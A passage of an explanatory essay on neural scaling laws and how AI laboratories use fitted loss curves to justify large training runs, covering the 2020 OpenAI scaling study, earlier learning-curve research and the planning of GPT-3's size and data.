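# Scaling-law curves as a justification for large training investments

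## The spending decision and the argument from curves

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It describes how a model's error falls as the model, its training data or the computing power used to train it grows. Companies that build large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use scaling laws to plan their biggest training runs and to argue that those runs are worth paying for.

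The argument from curves matters because a laboratory usually gets only one attempt at training its largest model, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) points out, so it has to estimate good settings beforehand. With small models it can try dozens of settings and keep the best. The cost of training the largest models has also grown. Around 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its day, on a desktop machine with two graphics processors for a few thousand dollars. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares that with an estimate of several million dollars for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of hundreds of millions for today's frontier systems. A laboratory must commit that money before anyone can see the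 result, and it cannot afford to repeat the run if the result disappoints. The evidence it has in advance is a curve fitted to the results of small, cheap runs.

### What the curves measure

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers test it on held-out text, which it did not see in training, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in four every time would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

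Some authors instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, the uncertainty of a guess among 20 equally likely tokens. The two numbers carry the same information, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats them as interchangeable in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

The other axis shows model size, dataset size or compute. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Dataset size, D, is the number of tokens in the dataset. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations) or in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. If the model passes over its data once, C is roughly 6 × N × D. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore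 takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

Loss often roughly follows a power law in compute, in which multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies loss by a fixed factor. Suppose a small run ends with a loss of 4.00, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.9. The middle column of this table, which uses invented numbers, shows the resulting losses.

| Compute (first run = 1) | Loss, pure power law | Loss, with a floor at 2.0 |
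|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.02 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 2.82 |
| 100,000 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

On ordinary axes, these points form a curve that drops steeply and then seems to go flat. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the values in the middle column form a straight line that can be extended with a ruler. The straight line makes it easy to miss how much more compute each further improvement takes. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 nats and the last by 0.26, but the last takes 10,000 times as much additional compute.

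Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero, and many fits include a constant, the irreducible loss, for the level it cannot go below. In the right-hand column this floor is 2.0, and the part of the loss above it shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase. The two columns differ by only 0.04 nats after three runs and by about 0.3 at the bottom. A laboratory with just the first three runs would need very clean measurements to tell which column its results followed. A power law with a floor is not a straight line on logarithmic axes. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that a fit without the floor can easily put the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls, at less than half its proper value.

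Any such curve also depends on how compute is split between model size and training text, and on the training recipe. A given amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. The training recipe is everything about the run except its scale (the architecture, the mix of data, the optimiser and its settings). A laboratory that changes the recipe needs a new curve, because each curve applies only to the recipe used to produce it.

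The loss also reflects only part of how a product is made. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

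### From a curve to a budget

Written out in full, the case for a large run has five steps:

1. (Fit) Small runs that share a training recipe fall on a smooth curve of loss against compute.
2. (Continuation) The curve goes on as far as the compute of the large run.
3. (Execution) The laboratory carries out the large run at least as well as it did the small ones.
4. (Usefulness) The lower loss brings more useful abilities.
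5. (Return) Those abilities earn more than they cost, and soon enough.

The points on the plot are evidence only for Fit, not for the other four, though a good plot makes this easy to forget. Continuation concerns a part of the axis that has no points yet. A long, straight line of points makes Continuation more plausible, and the best test is a forecast recorded before the large training run finished.

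Execution is easy to overlook because the usual definition of a scaling law assumes it is good. Barkeshli and colleagues define the loss at a given N and D as the lowest found in a search over learning rates, batch sizes and similar settings. A laboratory can do that search for its small models but mostly can't for the large one, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the same of very large runs. The laboratory is therefore using a curve that describes well-tuned models to predict the loss of a model it cannot tune in the same way.

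Loss doesn't measure how useful a model is to customers, so researchers have to test separately, task by task, whether a drop from 2.6 to 2.4 nats makes it better at writing contracts or finding bugs. The return on the investment also depends on prices, competitors, the cost of running the model for its users and how long it stays ahead, none of which is on the plot.

Each step builds on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. A laboratory that was 90% sure of every step, given the earlier ones, would be 59% sure of all five. This figure shows how much confidence can fall between a very good fit and a financial return, but it isn't the chance that the run pays off, because a model can miss its predicted loss and still sell. Laboratories also have reasons for training large models that don't depend on the last step. Ganguli and colleagues list scientific value and prestige alongside the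 economic motive, and say the benefits of prestige include easier recruitment and sales of unrelated services.

### How developers have made the case

Developers have made this argument in print. Ganguli and colleagues, all at Anthropic, wrote that "scaling laws de-risk investments in large models". In ordinary research, they argued, an institution puts in an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain result. With a scaling law, it can work out in advance the cost of reaching a given loss and compare that cost with the value of the result. As a result, they wrote, "a predictable amount can be invested for a relatively predictable return", and this predictability may help to justify the spending inside large institutions.

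The paper argues that the return is calculable provided that some economically valuable output improves smoothly with the loss. This condition covers Usefulness and a good part of Return. The paper first supports it with an appeal to averages. Nobody can predict which search queries or applications will gain from a better model, but a business that serves very many of them depends on average performance, which tends to improve as the loss falls. The paper also reports a small experiment that used language models of increasing size as film recommenders, on a standard dataset of ratings and with almost no task-specific data. The models' error fell smoothly as they grew. This is a reasonable illustration, but it covers only one task, and better rating predictions do not by themselves establish higher revenue. The paper's main thesis also weakens a strong reading of "de-risk", since it holds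 that specific abilities can appear abruptly and without warning even while the loss falls as predicted.

The same paper lists more modest uses for the curves, which depend on much less of the argument. A developer can use them to find the lowest loss achievable on a fixed budget, to test whether a change to the architecture still helps at larger scale, or to recognize a likely bug when a big model does no better than a smaller one. These uses help a laboratory spend a given sum well, but success at that is weak evidence about whether to spend the sum at all.

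In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and Anthropic, described scaling laws as "a powerful tool for driving investment". He wrote that they let research teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence of producing economically valuable systems. His main evidence is the sequence from OpenAI's first GPT to GPT-3. The designs hardly differ, but GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much compute. The first model could do little beyond simple text-labelling, while GPT-3 was practically useful across a wide range of language tasks. This is good evidence that scale had made models more useful up to that point. His evidence of financial returns is weaker. As a sign of GPT-4's economic value, Bowman mentions the multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI that its development helped to prompt, but this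 is evidence of what an investor expected to earn rather than of what the model earned. He also adds a large qualification, that a laboratory training a new frontier model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be rightly confident of getting valuable abilities but can't say which.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a bolder version of the case in February 2025. In his essay *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". Taken alone, this is close to an argument against spending, because each equal gain in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the one before. The investment keeps paying only if the value of each gain rises just as steeply. Altman asserts that it does, calling the value of linearly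 increasing intelligence "super-exponential", and concludes that there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. The case therefore rests on Return, a step for which the essay offers no measurement comparable to the scaling laws. Altman also writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. That brings in more users but shortens the time in which a laboratory can charge a premium for any one model, which is why the fifth step has to include "soon enough".

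It is hard to establish from outside how much such arguments have influenced investment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) attributes the explosion of AI capital investment in the 2020s largely to faith in the predictive power of scaling laws. This is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing what information boards and investors had when they made their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more cautiously that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as useful guidance, and that the laws inform major investment decisions. It adds that scaling laws are regularities without a mathematical guarantee, and that they predict technical metrics rather than value to the user.

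### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers extended curves to decide whether a training run was worthwhile before language models were of commercial interest. *Learning Curves* (1993), by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, addressed this decision for networks that read handwritten digits. Training every candidate network on the full database was impractical. The shortcut was to train all the candidates on a small sample and keep the best, but this could pick the wrong network. In the paper's example, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 training examples was no longer the best once the database passed 15,000.

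Their remedy was to measure each network at several small sizes and extrapolate. They assumed that the error on new examples falls towards a floor *a* as a power law in the number of training examples *l*, and that the error on the training examples rises towards the same floor:

test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α

The sum of the two errors is then the constant 2a, and the difference is 2b / l^α. On logarithmic axes the sum is a flat line and the difference is a straight line sloping down, so all three unknowns can be read off the two lines. The researchers applied this method to a modified version of LeNet, an early digit-reading network. After 12,000 examples, it was clear that the new version would beat the old one on the full 60,000. They wanted to know by how much, and whether the gain would justify three weeks of training. Extrapolating from three measured points,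 they predicted an error less than half that of the old network. They ran the training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

This is the modern argument on a smaller scale, where a wrong forecast would have wasted only three weeks. It was also better supported, because the plot measured error at reading digits, which was the machine's job, so a better score translated almost directly into a more useful machine.

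At Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested whether such curves hold widely in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger slices of each dataset, each about twice the size of the last, using roughly 50 years of processor time in all. In every domain, error fell as a power law of the amount of data. Theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured slopes were much shallower, with exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. Models that predict text word by word had among the shallowest, at about −0.066. Halving the error takes four times the data with an exponent of −0.5, but tens of thousands of times the data with −0.066, even if the error has no floor.

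Better architectures shifted the curves down without making them steeper. This finding was attractive for a company. Hestness and colleagues concluded that the search for new architectures depends on "unreliable epiphany", whereas more data and compute are a "lower-risk complement" whose costs can be estimated. They treated the idea that better accuracy makes better products as a widespread belief and did not test it.

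One detail of their work is directly relevant to Execution. The language models began to drift off the line at larger data sizes, starting at 10% of the dataset for the word models and 2% for the models that predict text character by character. The team responded by searching harder for better settings, which was feasible at that scale, and larger batch sizes and learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

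These curves had only data on the horizontal axis. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into a single formula. Away from the region where a model is barely better than guessing, its core is

error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c

with *n* for the amount of data, *m* for the number of parameters and *c* for the floor. The formula makes it possible to ask how big a model a given dataset can use, or which combination reaches a target error with the least compute. They then tested it by extrapolation. They fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the data, and predicted the larger ones. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the predictions were off by 4.5% on average, and on WikiText-103, a body of Wikipedia text, by 0.5%.

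That is impressive accuracy for such a simple formula, but the study had limits that matter to anyone who wants to base an investment on the formula. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept learning rates and similar settings fixed at every size, and acknowledged this as a limitation of their method. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters and learned from 100 million words, and training it was cheap enough that they could check the formula's prediction directly. OpenAI's 2020 study extended the method to much larger models and added compute as a separate variable.

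## How the 2020 study fitted loss to size, data and compute

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and eight colleagues, all at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured how a language model's loss changes with its size, the amount of training text and the compute used to train it. The paper gave a formula for predicting loss from a given amount of compute, and a rule for how large a model to train with it. GPT-3, later the same year, was the first large test of both.

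### The training runs

Nearly all the models were Transformers, the design behind every GPT model. A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. The smallest model in the study had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion.

The text came from WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. It holds about 23 billion tokens, of which the team set aside 660 million for testing. To see the effect of limited text, they also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

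Many other settings stayed the same from run to run. The models shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and most used sequences of 1,024 tokens. A standard run made 250,000 parameter updates, each based on a batch of 524,288 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the dataset. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, rose over the first 3,000 updates and then fell gradually to zero.

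The team then varied the shape of the models while holding the number of parameters roughly constant, and found that shape had little effect on loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This makes it easier to plot loss against size, because there is no need to search for the best shape at every size. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, found that shape also mattered little in later models. Ratios of width to depth between about 20 and 180 added less than 5% to the part of the loss above its floor.

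One choice in the counting had large consequences. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each vocabulary entry and each position in the text into a list of numbers. What remains is the number of non-embedding parameters:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The 48-layer model has about 1.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings, and the vocabulary table would add only 80 million. A model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million, while its vocabulary table holds 6.4 million. When the team counted the embeddings, models of different depths fell on different lines of loss against size, but when it left them out, nearly all the models fell on the same line.

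The factor of 6 in the estimate C ≈ 6ND comes from counting operations. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about another 4N. The total is about 6N per token, and D is the number of tokens processed in the run, including repeats.

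The formula leaves out the operations a Transformer uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which would add about 5% for the 48-layer model. For a standard training run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives 6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 131 billion tokens, or about 14 petaflop/s-days.

### Three fits, and the one a planner needs

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each thing that can hold a model back.

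| What limits the model | Fitted loss (nats per token) | Conditions | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample text, training almost to convergence | 16% lower loss |
| Data | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | Large model, training stops when test loss stops falling | 20% lower loss |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | Ample text, best model size for the budget, efficient batch size | 11% lower loss |

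The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The relation between loss and data has the least support, because it held over little more than two orders of magnitude, compared with six for parameters and eight for compute.

A further formula covers models that are short of both parameters and text:

loss = [(N_c / N)^0.74 + D_c / D]^0.103

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants. If text is plentiful, the second term becomes negligible, leaving a power law in N. By this formula, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid a higher loss from too little data. The formula fitted the results very well except on the smallest subset of the data, where one pass took only 40 updates. It has no floor on the loss, unlike the formula Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a few months earlier.

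The third fit in the table matches a planner's situation, because money buys compute and this fit gives the loss for each amount of compute, assuming a compute-optimal model size. The first two fits cover training a model until it stops improving and using a very large model on a small dataset. They show the best result possible with a given model or dataset, but not with a given sum of money.

There are in fact two compute fits in the study, with exponents of 0.057 and 0.050, and the difference between them matters for extrapolation. The steeper one comes straight from the measurements, in which every model used the same batch size. Up to a certain point, a larger batch gives a more accurate update and reduces the number of updates needed. Beyond this critical batch size, most of the extra tokens are wasted. The critical size grows as the loss falls, roughly doubling for every 13% reduction.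 If B is the batch size and B_crit the critical one, the least compute that could have reached the same loss is

C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

At a loss of 5, the fitted critical batch size is about 94,000 tokens, so a run with the standard batch of 524,288 tokens uses 6.6 times the minimum compute. At a loss of 3, the critical size is about 1.1 million tokens, and the run uses only 1.5 times the minimum. This greater inefficiency made the small runs look worse and the raw line too steep. Extended to 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the raw line gives a loss of 1.52 and the corrected line 1.68. A laboratory that used the raw line would therefore expect a lower loss than the corrected line predicts even for perfectly efficient training.

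Kaplan and colleagues recommended using the corrected line for predictions, and the compute figures in the rest of this section refer to C_min. One weakness of the correction is that the team did not repeat all the runs at efficient batch sizes. They measured the critical batch size on two models and used the formula to adjust the rest, and they wrote that they were not especially confident in it far outside the range they had explored.

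### What ten times the compute buys

With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.891, a reduction of about 11%. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or 2^20, times the compute, which is about a million times as much. It takes about 9,000 times as many parameters if only model size limits the loss, and about 1,500 times as much text if only the amount of data does.

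Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in the study's own plot, compute rises by a factor of a million, from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop/s-days, as the loss falls from 6 to 3. The essay then defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This high power isn't apparent from the shape of the plotted line, because each axis covers only the range of the data and any power law runs from corner to corner regardless of its slope. The essay concludes that the laws prove "poor but predictable scaling". It says they impressed people anyway because the largest runs of the time were cheap enough that a rich company could afford to multiply their cost by thousands.

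A percentage change in loss is hard to interpret by itself. The fit predicts a loss of 2.66 nats at one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 at ten. The model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) therefore rises from 7.0% to 9.4%, an increase of a third. Whether that is worth ten times the money depends on what the better predictions allow the model to do. The improvement is easy to detect, though. At this scale, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.29 nats and a doubling lowers it by only 0.09. In the study, training runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by about 0.02 nats, and runs with different learning-rate schedules varied by about 0.05.

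A laboratory also can't keep halving the loss, even if it can use a million times more compute each time. The next halving, from 2.66 to 1.33, would take a million petaflop/s-days, but Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail long before that, at a loss of around 1.7. The factor of a million describes an improvement they observed between very small and moderately large runs, not the compute needed for the next halving.

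### How large a model to train

Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a lower loss than smaller ones after the same number of updates, but each update takes more compute. The best size for a fixed compute budget is in between, because a model that is too small stops improving before the compute runs out, and one that is too large gets too few updates to learn much.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute by comparing the learning curves of all their models and noting which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute. Since compute is proportional to model size times training tokens, the amount of text could grow only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much text.

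| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Best model size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion |
| 10 | 2.37 | 7 billion | 37 billion |
| 100 | 2.11 | 37 billion | 69 billion |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 200 billion | 130 billion |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion |

The first column gives the minimum compute. Training at the critical batch size, which the token counts assume, takes about twice as much. The number of training tokens per parameter falls from about 15 in the first row to about 0.2 in the last.

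The second method was a calculation. The team fitted a formula to the learning curves:

loss = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are constants, and S is the number of updates, corrected for batch size. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever, and the second is the extra loss from stopping after S updates. With compute fixed, a larger N means a smaller S, so the first term falls while the second rises. The best size is where these two changes balance. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the second term is then 0.077/0.76 of the first, or about 10%.

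This result led to the study's most surprising advice, which is to stop training while the model is still improving. Whatever the compute budget, training should end when the loss is about 10% above the level at which it would eventually settle. Researchers usually trained for much longer. Compared with a smaller model trained until its loss is 2% above its final level, the recommended model is 2.7 times as large but reaches the same loss with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. Finishing training is therefore inefficient, because the same compute would achieve a lower loss with a larger model.

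The calculation also predicts that loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.054, and that model size grows with an exponent of 0.71. The team read close values, 0.050 and 0.73, off the learning curves. This agreement shows that the formulas are consistent with one another, but it is weaker evidence about larger models because both methods rely on the same small runs.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data," although the first table shows loss falling faster with data (0.095) than with parameters (0.076). The exponents don't contradict this advice, because each describes how loss falls with one quantity when the others are plentiful. Under a fixed budget, every quantity is limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a larger model needs fewer tokens and fewer updates to reach a given loss.

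The rule had two advantages for planners. First, a laboratory could depart from the best model size, because a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needed only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. It could choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run for users, or a larger one that needs fewer updates. Second, using more compute hardly lengthened the training run. Most of the additional text could go into larger batches, which a laboratory can spread over more machines, so the number of updates grew with compute only as C^0.03.

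But the exponent of 0.73 was uncertain. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, point out that it was 0.88 before the correction for batch size, so the rule depended substantially on a calculation. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended short runs but had tested them less carefully than long ones. They acknowledged that a run that stops early may do better with a higher learning rate, and that they had not tried this. Later work lowered the exponent to about 0.5, which means that model and text should grow at the same rate. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the difference to leaving out the embeddings in a study of small models.

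### Why the curves could not go on forever

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their lines were bending at the upper end, though they knew that the irreducible loss must bend them somewhere. The lack of a visible bend is weak evidence that the bend is far away. Pearce and Song generated artificial results from a formula with a floor of about 1.8 nats, restricted them to the range of model sizes in the 2020 study, and left out the embeddings as that study had done. A power law with no floor fitted those results well.

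The study's fits for data and compute also contradict each other at high enough compute, which limits how far its predictions can extend. Under the allocation rule, the amount of training text grows only as C^0.27. The data fit has the lowest attainable loss falling as the amount of text to the power −0.095, or roughly as C^−0.03. The compute fit has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.050. If both trends continue, the compute fit eventually predicts a lower loss than a model of any size could reach with that text.

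Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the lines cross near 10^4 petaflop/s-days and 10^12 parameters, at a loss of about 1.7. They warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move it a long way. They concluded that at least one of their laws must fail at or before that point. The point is at about 700 times both the size of their largest model and the compute of a standard run of that model, which is closer than the many orders of magnitude they described. A company willing to raise its spending quickly could reach it within a few years.

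Kaplan and colleagues also suggested, more speculatively, that the crossing might mark the point where a Transformer has extracted everything that can be reliably learned from text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Nine months later, a team with many of the same members fitted similar laws to images, video and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). In most of those domains they could add a floor for the loss to the formula. For language they could not estimate the floor meaningfully, even with results from the largest models then available, so 1.7 remained a conjecture.

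Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of low-resolution images, and noted that any two straight lines with different slopes have to cross. They suggested that a small model learns only part of what it could from a passage on first reading, so a larger model can gain a lot by learning more. As models grow, they come closer to learning everything on the first reading. A still larger model would then gain little from the same text, and the laboratory would need more text instead. The compute line would bend until it followed the data line. If this is right, the advice to put most new compute into model size holds only for a limited range, and laboratories that kept following it would eventually leave that range.

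### What else the study left open

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that without one it is hard to say when to trust them. This is a serious problem for an investor, who has no theory to predict how far a line should continue or what would make it bend, and whose only evidence is that the line has been straight so far. Kaplan and colleagues did check that power laws fitted better than alternatives such as logarithms, and they left one-layer models out of the fits because the step from one layer to two produced a visible lump in the data.

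Theory has made some progress since then. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, rigorous results now cover simple models and some shallow networks, but not the Transformer. Two less rigorous proposals from 2026 get closer to real language models, but they give different explanations for what sets the exponents.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the data exponent from measurements of the text. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. Both follow power laws, with exponents β and γ. More training data lets a model detect fainter correlations over longer distances, and the theory predicts a data exponent of γ/(2β). This prediction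 matched the measured slopes for small models trained on Wikipedia articles and on a collection of simple stories. The theory covers only the case where data limits performance, so it doesn't yet provide the compute curve that a planner needs.

Liu and Gore argue that general features of Transformers and their training fix the exponents, which hardly depend on the text. In their account, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6). This is compatible with the 2020 study's much smaller exponent of 0.050, because that exponent describes the whole loss, including the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) makes the same distinction when it compares that study with later ones. If the text sets the exponent, as the other theory holds, a laboratory with better data might get a steeper curve, and each further increase in compute would reduce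 the loss more. If Liu and Gore are right, better data can lower the curve but can't change how quickly the returns diminish.

The study also left gaps in how to carry out a much larger training run. Kaplan and colleagues tuned their learning rates but conceded that they might have missed other important settings. For most runs they used a rule of thumb in which the learning rate falls with the logarithm of the model's size. They noted that the rule breaks down above 10 billion parameters, and it gives a learning rate of zero at about 12 billion. Their loss curve could be extended to a model of 100 billion parameters, but the rule could not set the learning rate for training it.

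The study also provides little evidence about usefulness. The team tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, and found that loss fell alongside the loss on WebText2, with a roughly constant gap between them. This shows that the models had learned more than the quirks of one collection, but these tests still measured only loss. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a machine-learning practitioner, argues that clear scaling laws exist only for validation loss on a fixed kind of text, and that people routinely apply the idea more widely than the evidence supports.

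Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss brings better performance on relevant language tasks, calling this an important question for future work. They suspected that smooth progress in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability, much as the steady growth of an economy does not show which technologies are behind it.

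## How the curves were used to plan GPT-3

In May 2020, four months after the scaling study, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company built and tested the model. GPT-3 would test the curves from the scaling study, and all ten researchers who wrote that study are among the paper's 31 authors.

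In the conference version of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues say they extrapolated earlier trends "another two orders of magnitude" to find out whether scaling keeps improving performance. They trace those trends to OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, GPT-3's 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor. That paper found fairly steady improvement over about one order of magnitude. Brown and colleagues credit the scaling study with confirming the trend much more rigorously.

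The longer version explains that, because loss fell smoothly with scale and correlated well with performance on many tasks, the researchers thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly too. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. The scaling study had measured only loss, so this hope was a hypothesis, and GPT-3 was the test of it. In terms of the five steps, the curves supported Fit and made Continuation plausible, but training GPT-3 was also a bet on Usefulness.

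### What the team took from the study

The scaling study most clearly influenced GPT-3's balance between model size and amount of training text. Citing the study, Brown and colleagues say they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters to RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million. Both used roughly 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, but the GPT-3 model processed only 300 billion tokens in training, compared with 2 trillion for RoBERTa-Large.

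The advice made the final model much larger. T5, another leading model of the time, had up to 11 billion parameters and processed a trillion tokens. If OpenAI had also used a trillion tokens, the compute it spent on GPT-3 would have trained a model of only about 52 billion parameters.

The team trained eight models, each on 300 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
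|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 0.5 million | 0.0006 | 2.6 |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.5 million | 0.0003 | 7.4 |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 0.5 million | 0.00025 | 16 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1 million | 0.0002 | 28 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 1 million | 0.00016 | 55 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2 million | 0.00012 | 139 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 2 million | 0.0001 | 268 |
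| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 3.2 million | 0.00006 | 3,640 |

The scaling study had found that a model's shape hardly affects its loss, so the engineers could choose the shape to suit their hardware. A model of 175 billion parameters doesn't fit on one processor, so they had to divide it among many. They chose the number of layers and the width to spread the work evenly and keep the processors busy. The ratio of width to depth varies threefold across the eight models, which would have made their losses hard to compare if shape had mattered much.

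To choose the batch size, the team measured the gradient noise scale during training. Each update moves the parameters in a direction estimated from a batch of text. The noise scale measures how much the estimates from individual examples vary, relative to the size of their average. The higher the noise scale, the larger the batch can usefully be. Because the team measured the noise directly, it didn't have to extrapolate Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the critical batch size. The batches started at 32,000 tokens and grew to full size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens of training.

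The study's rule of thumb for the learning rate breaks down for the two largest models, so OpenAI had to set the rate another way. It used 0.00006 for the largest model, a tenth of the rate for the smallest.

OpenAI also changed the training data and model design for GPT-3. It gathered about 500 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the scaling study had used. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered for quality. It sampled more heavily from the sources it thought best, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. The models were also trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024, and in alternate layers attention was limited to some of the earlier tokens.

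Strictly speaking, a new training recipe needs its own scaling curve, and the seven smaller models provided one. Together they used about 515 petaflop/s-days, or 14% of what the largest model used, so checking a trend on smaller models takes little compute compared with the largest run. But Brown and colleagues present these models as a test of the power law and a comparison for GPT-3, not as the basis of a forecast made beforehand.

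### What the formulas would have recommended

OpenAI followed the direction of the study's advice but not its numbers. This can be checked with a short calculation, which appears in neither paper. The appendix on GPT-3's compute multiplies 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The 2020 formulas use the minimum compute, C_min, which is half of what a run at the critical batch size takes. Suppose, then, that GPT-3's C_min was half the total, or 1,820 petaflop/s-days. This gives

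best model size = 1.3 billion × 1,820^0.73 ≈ 310 billion parameters

training text = 20 billion × 1,820^0.27 ≈ 150 billion tokens

OpenAI's model was a little over half that size, and it trained on twice as much text.

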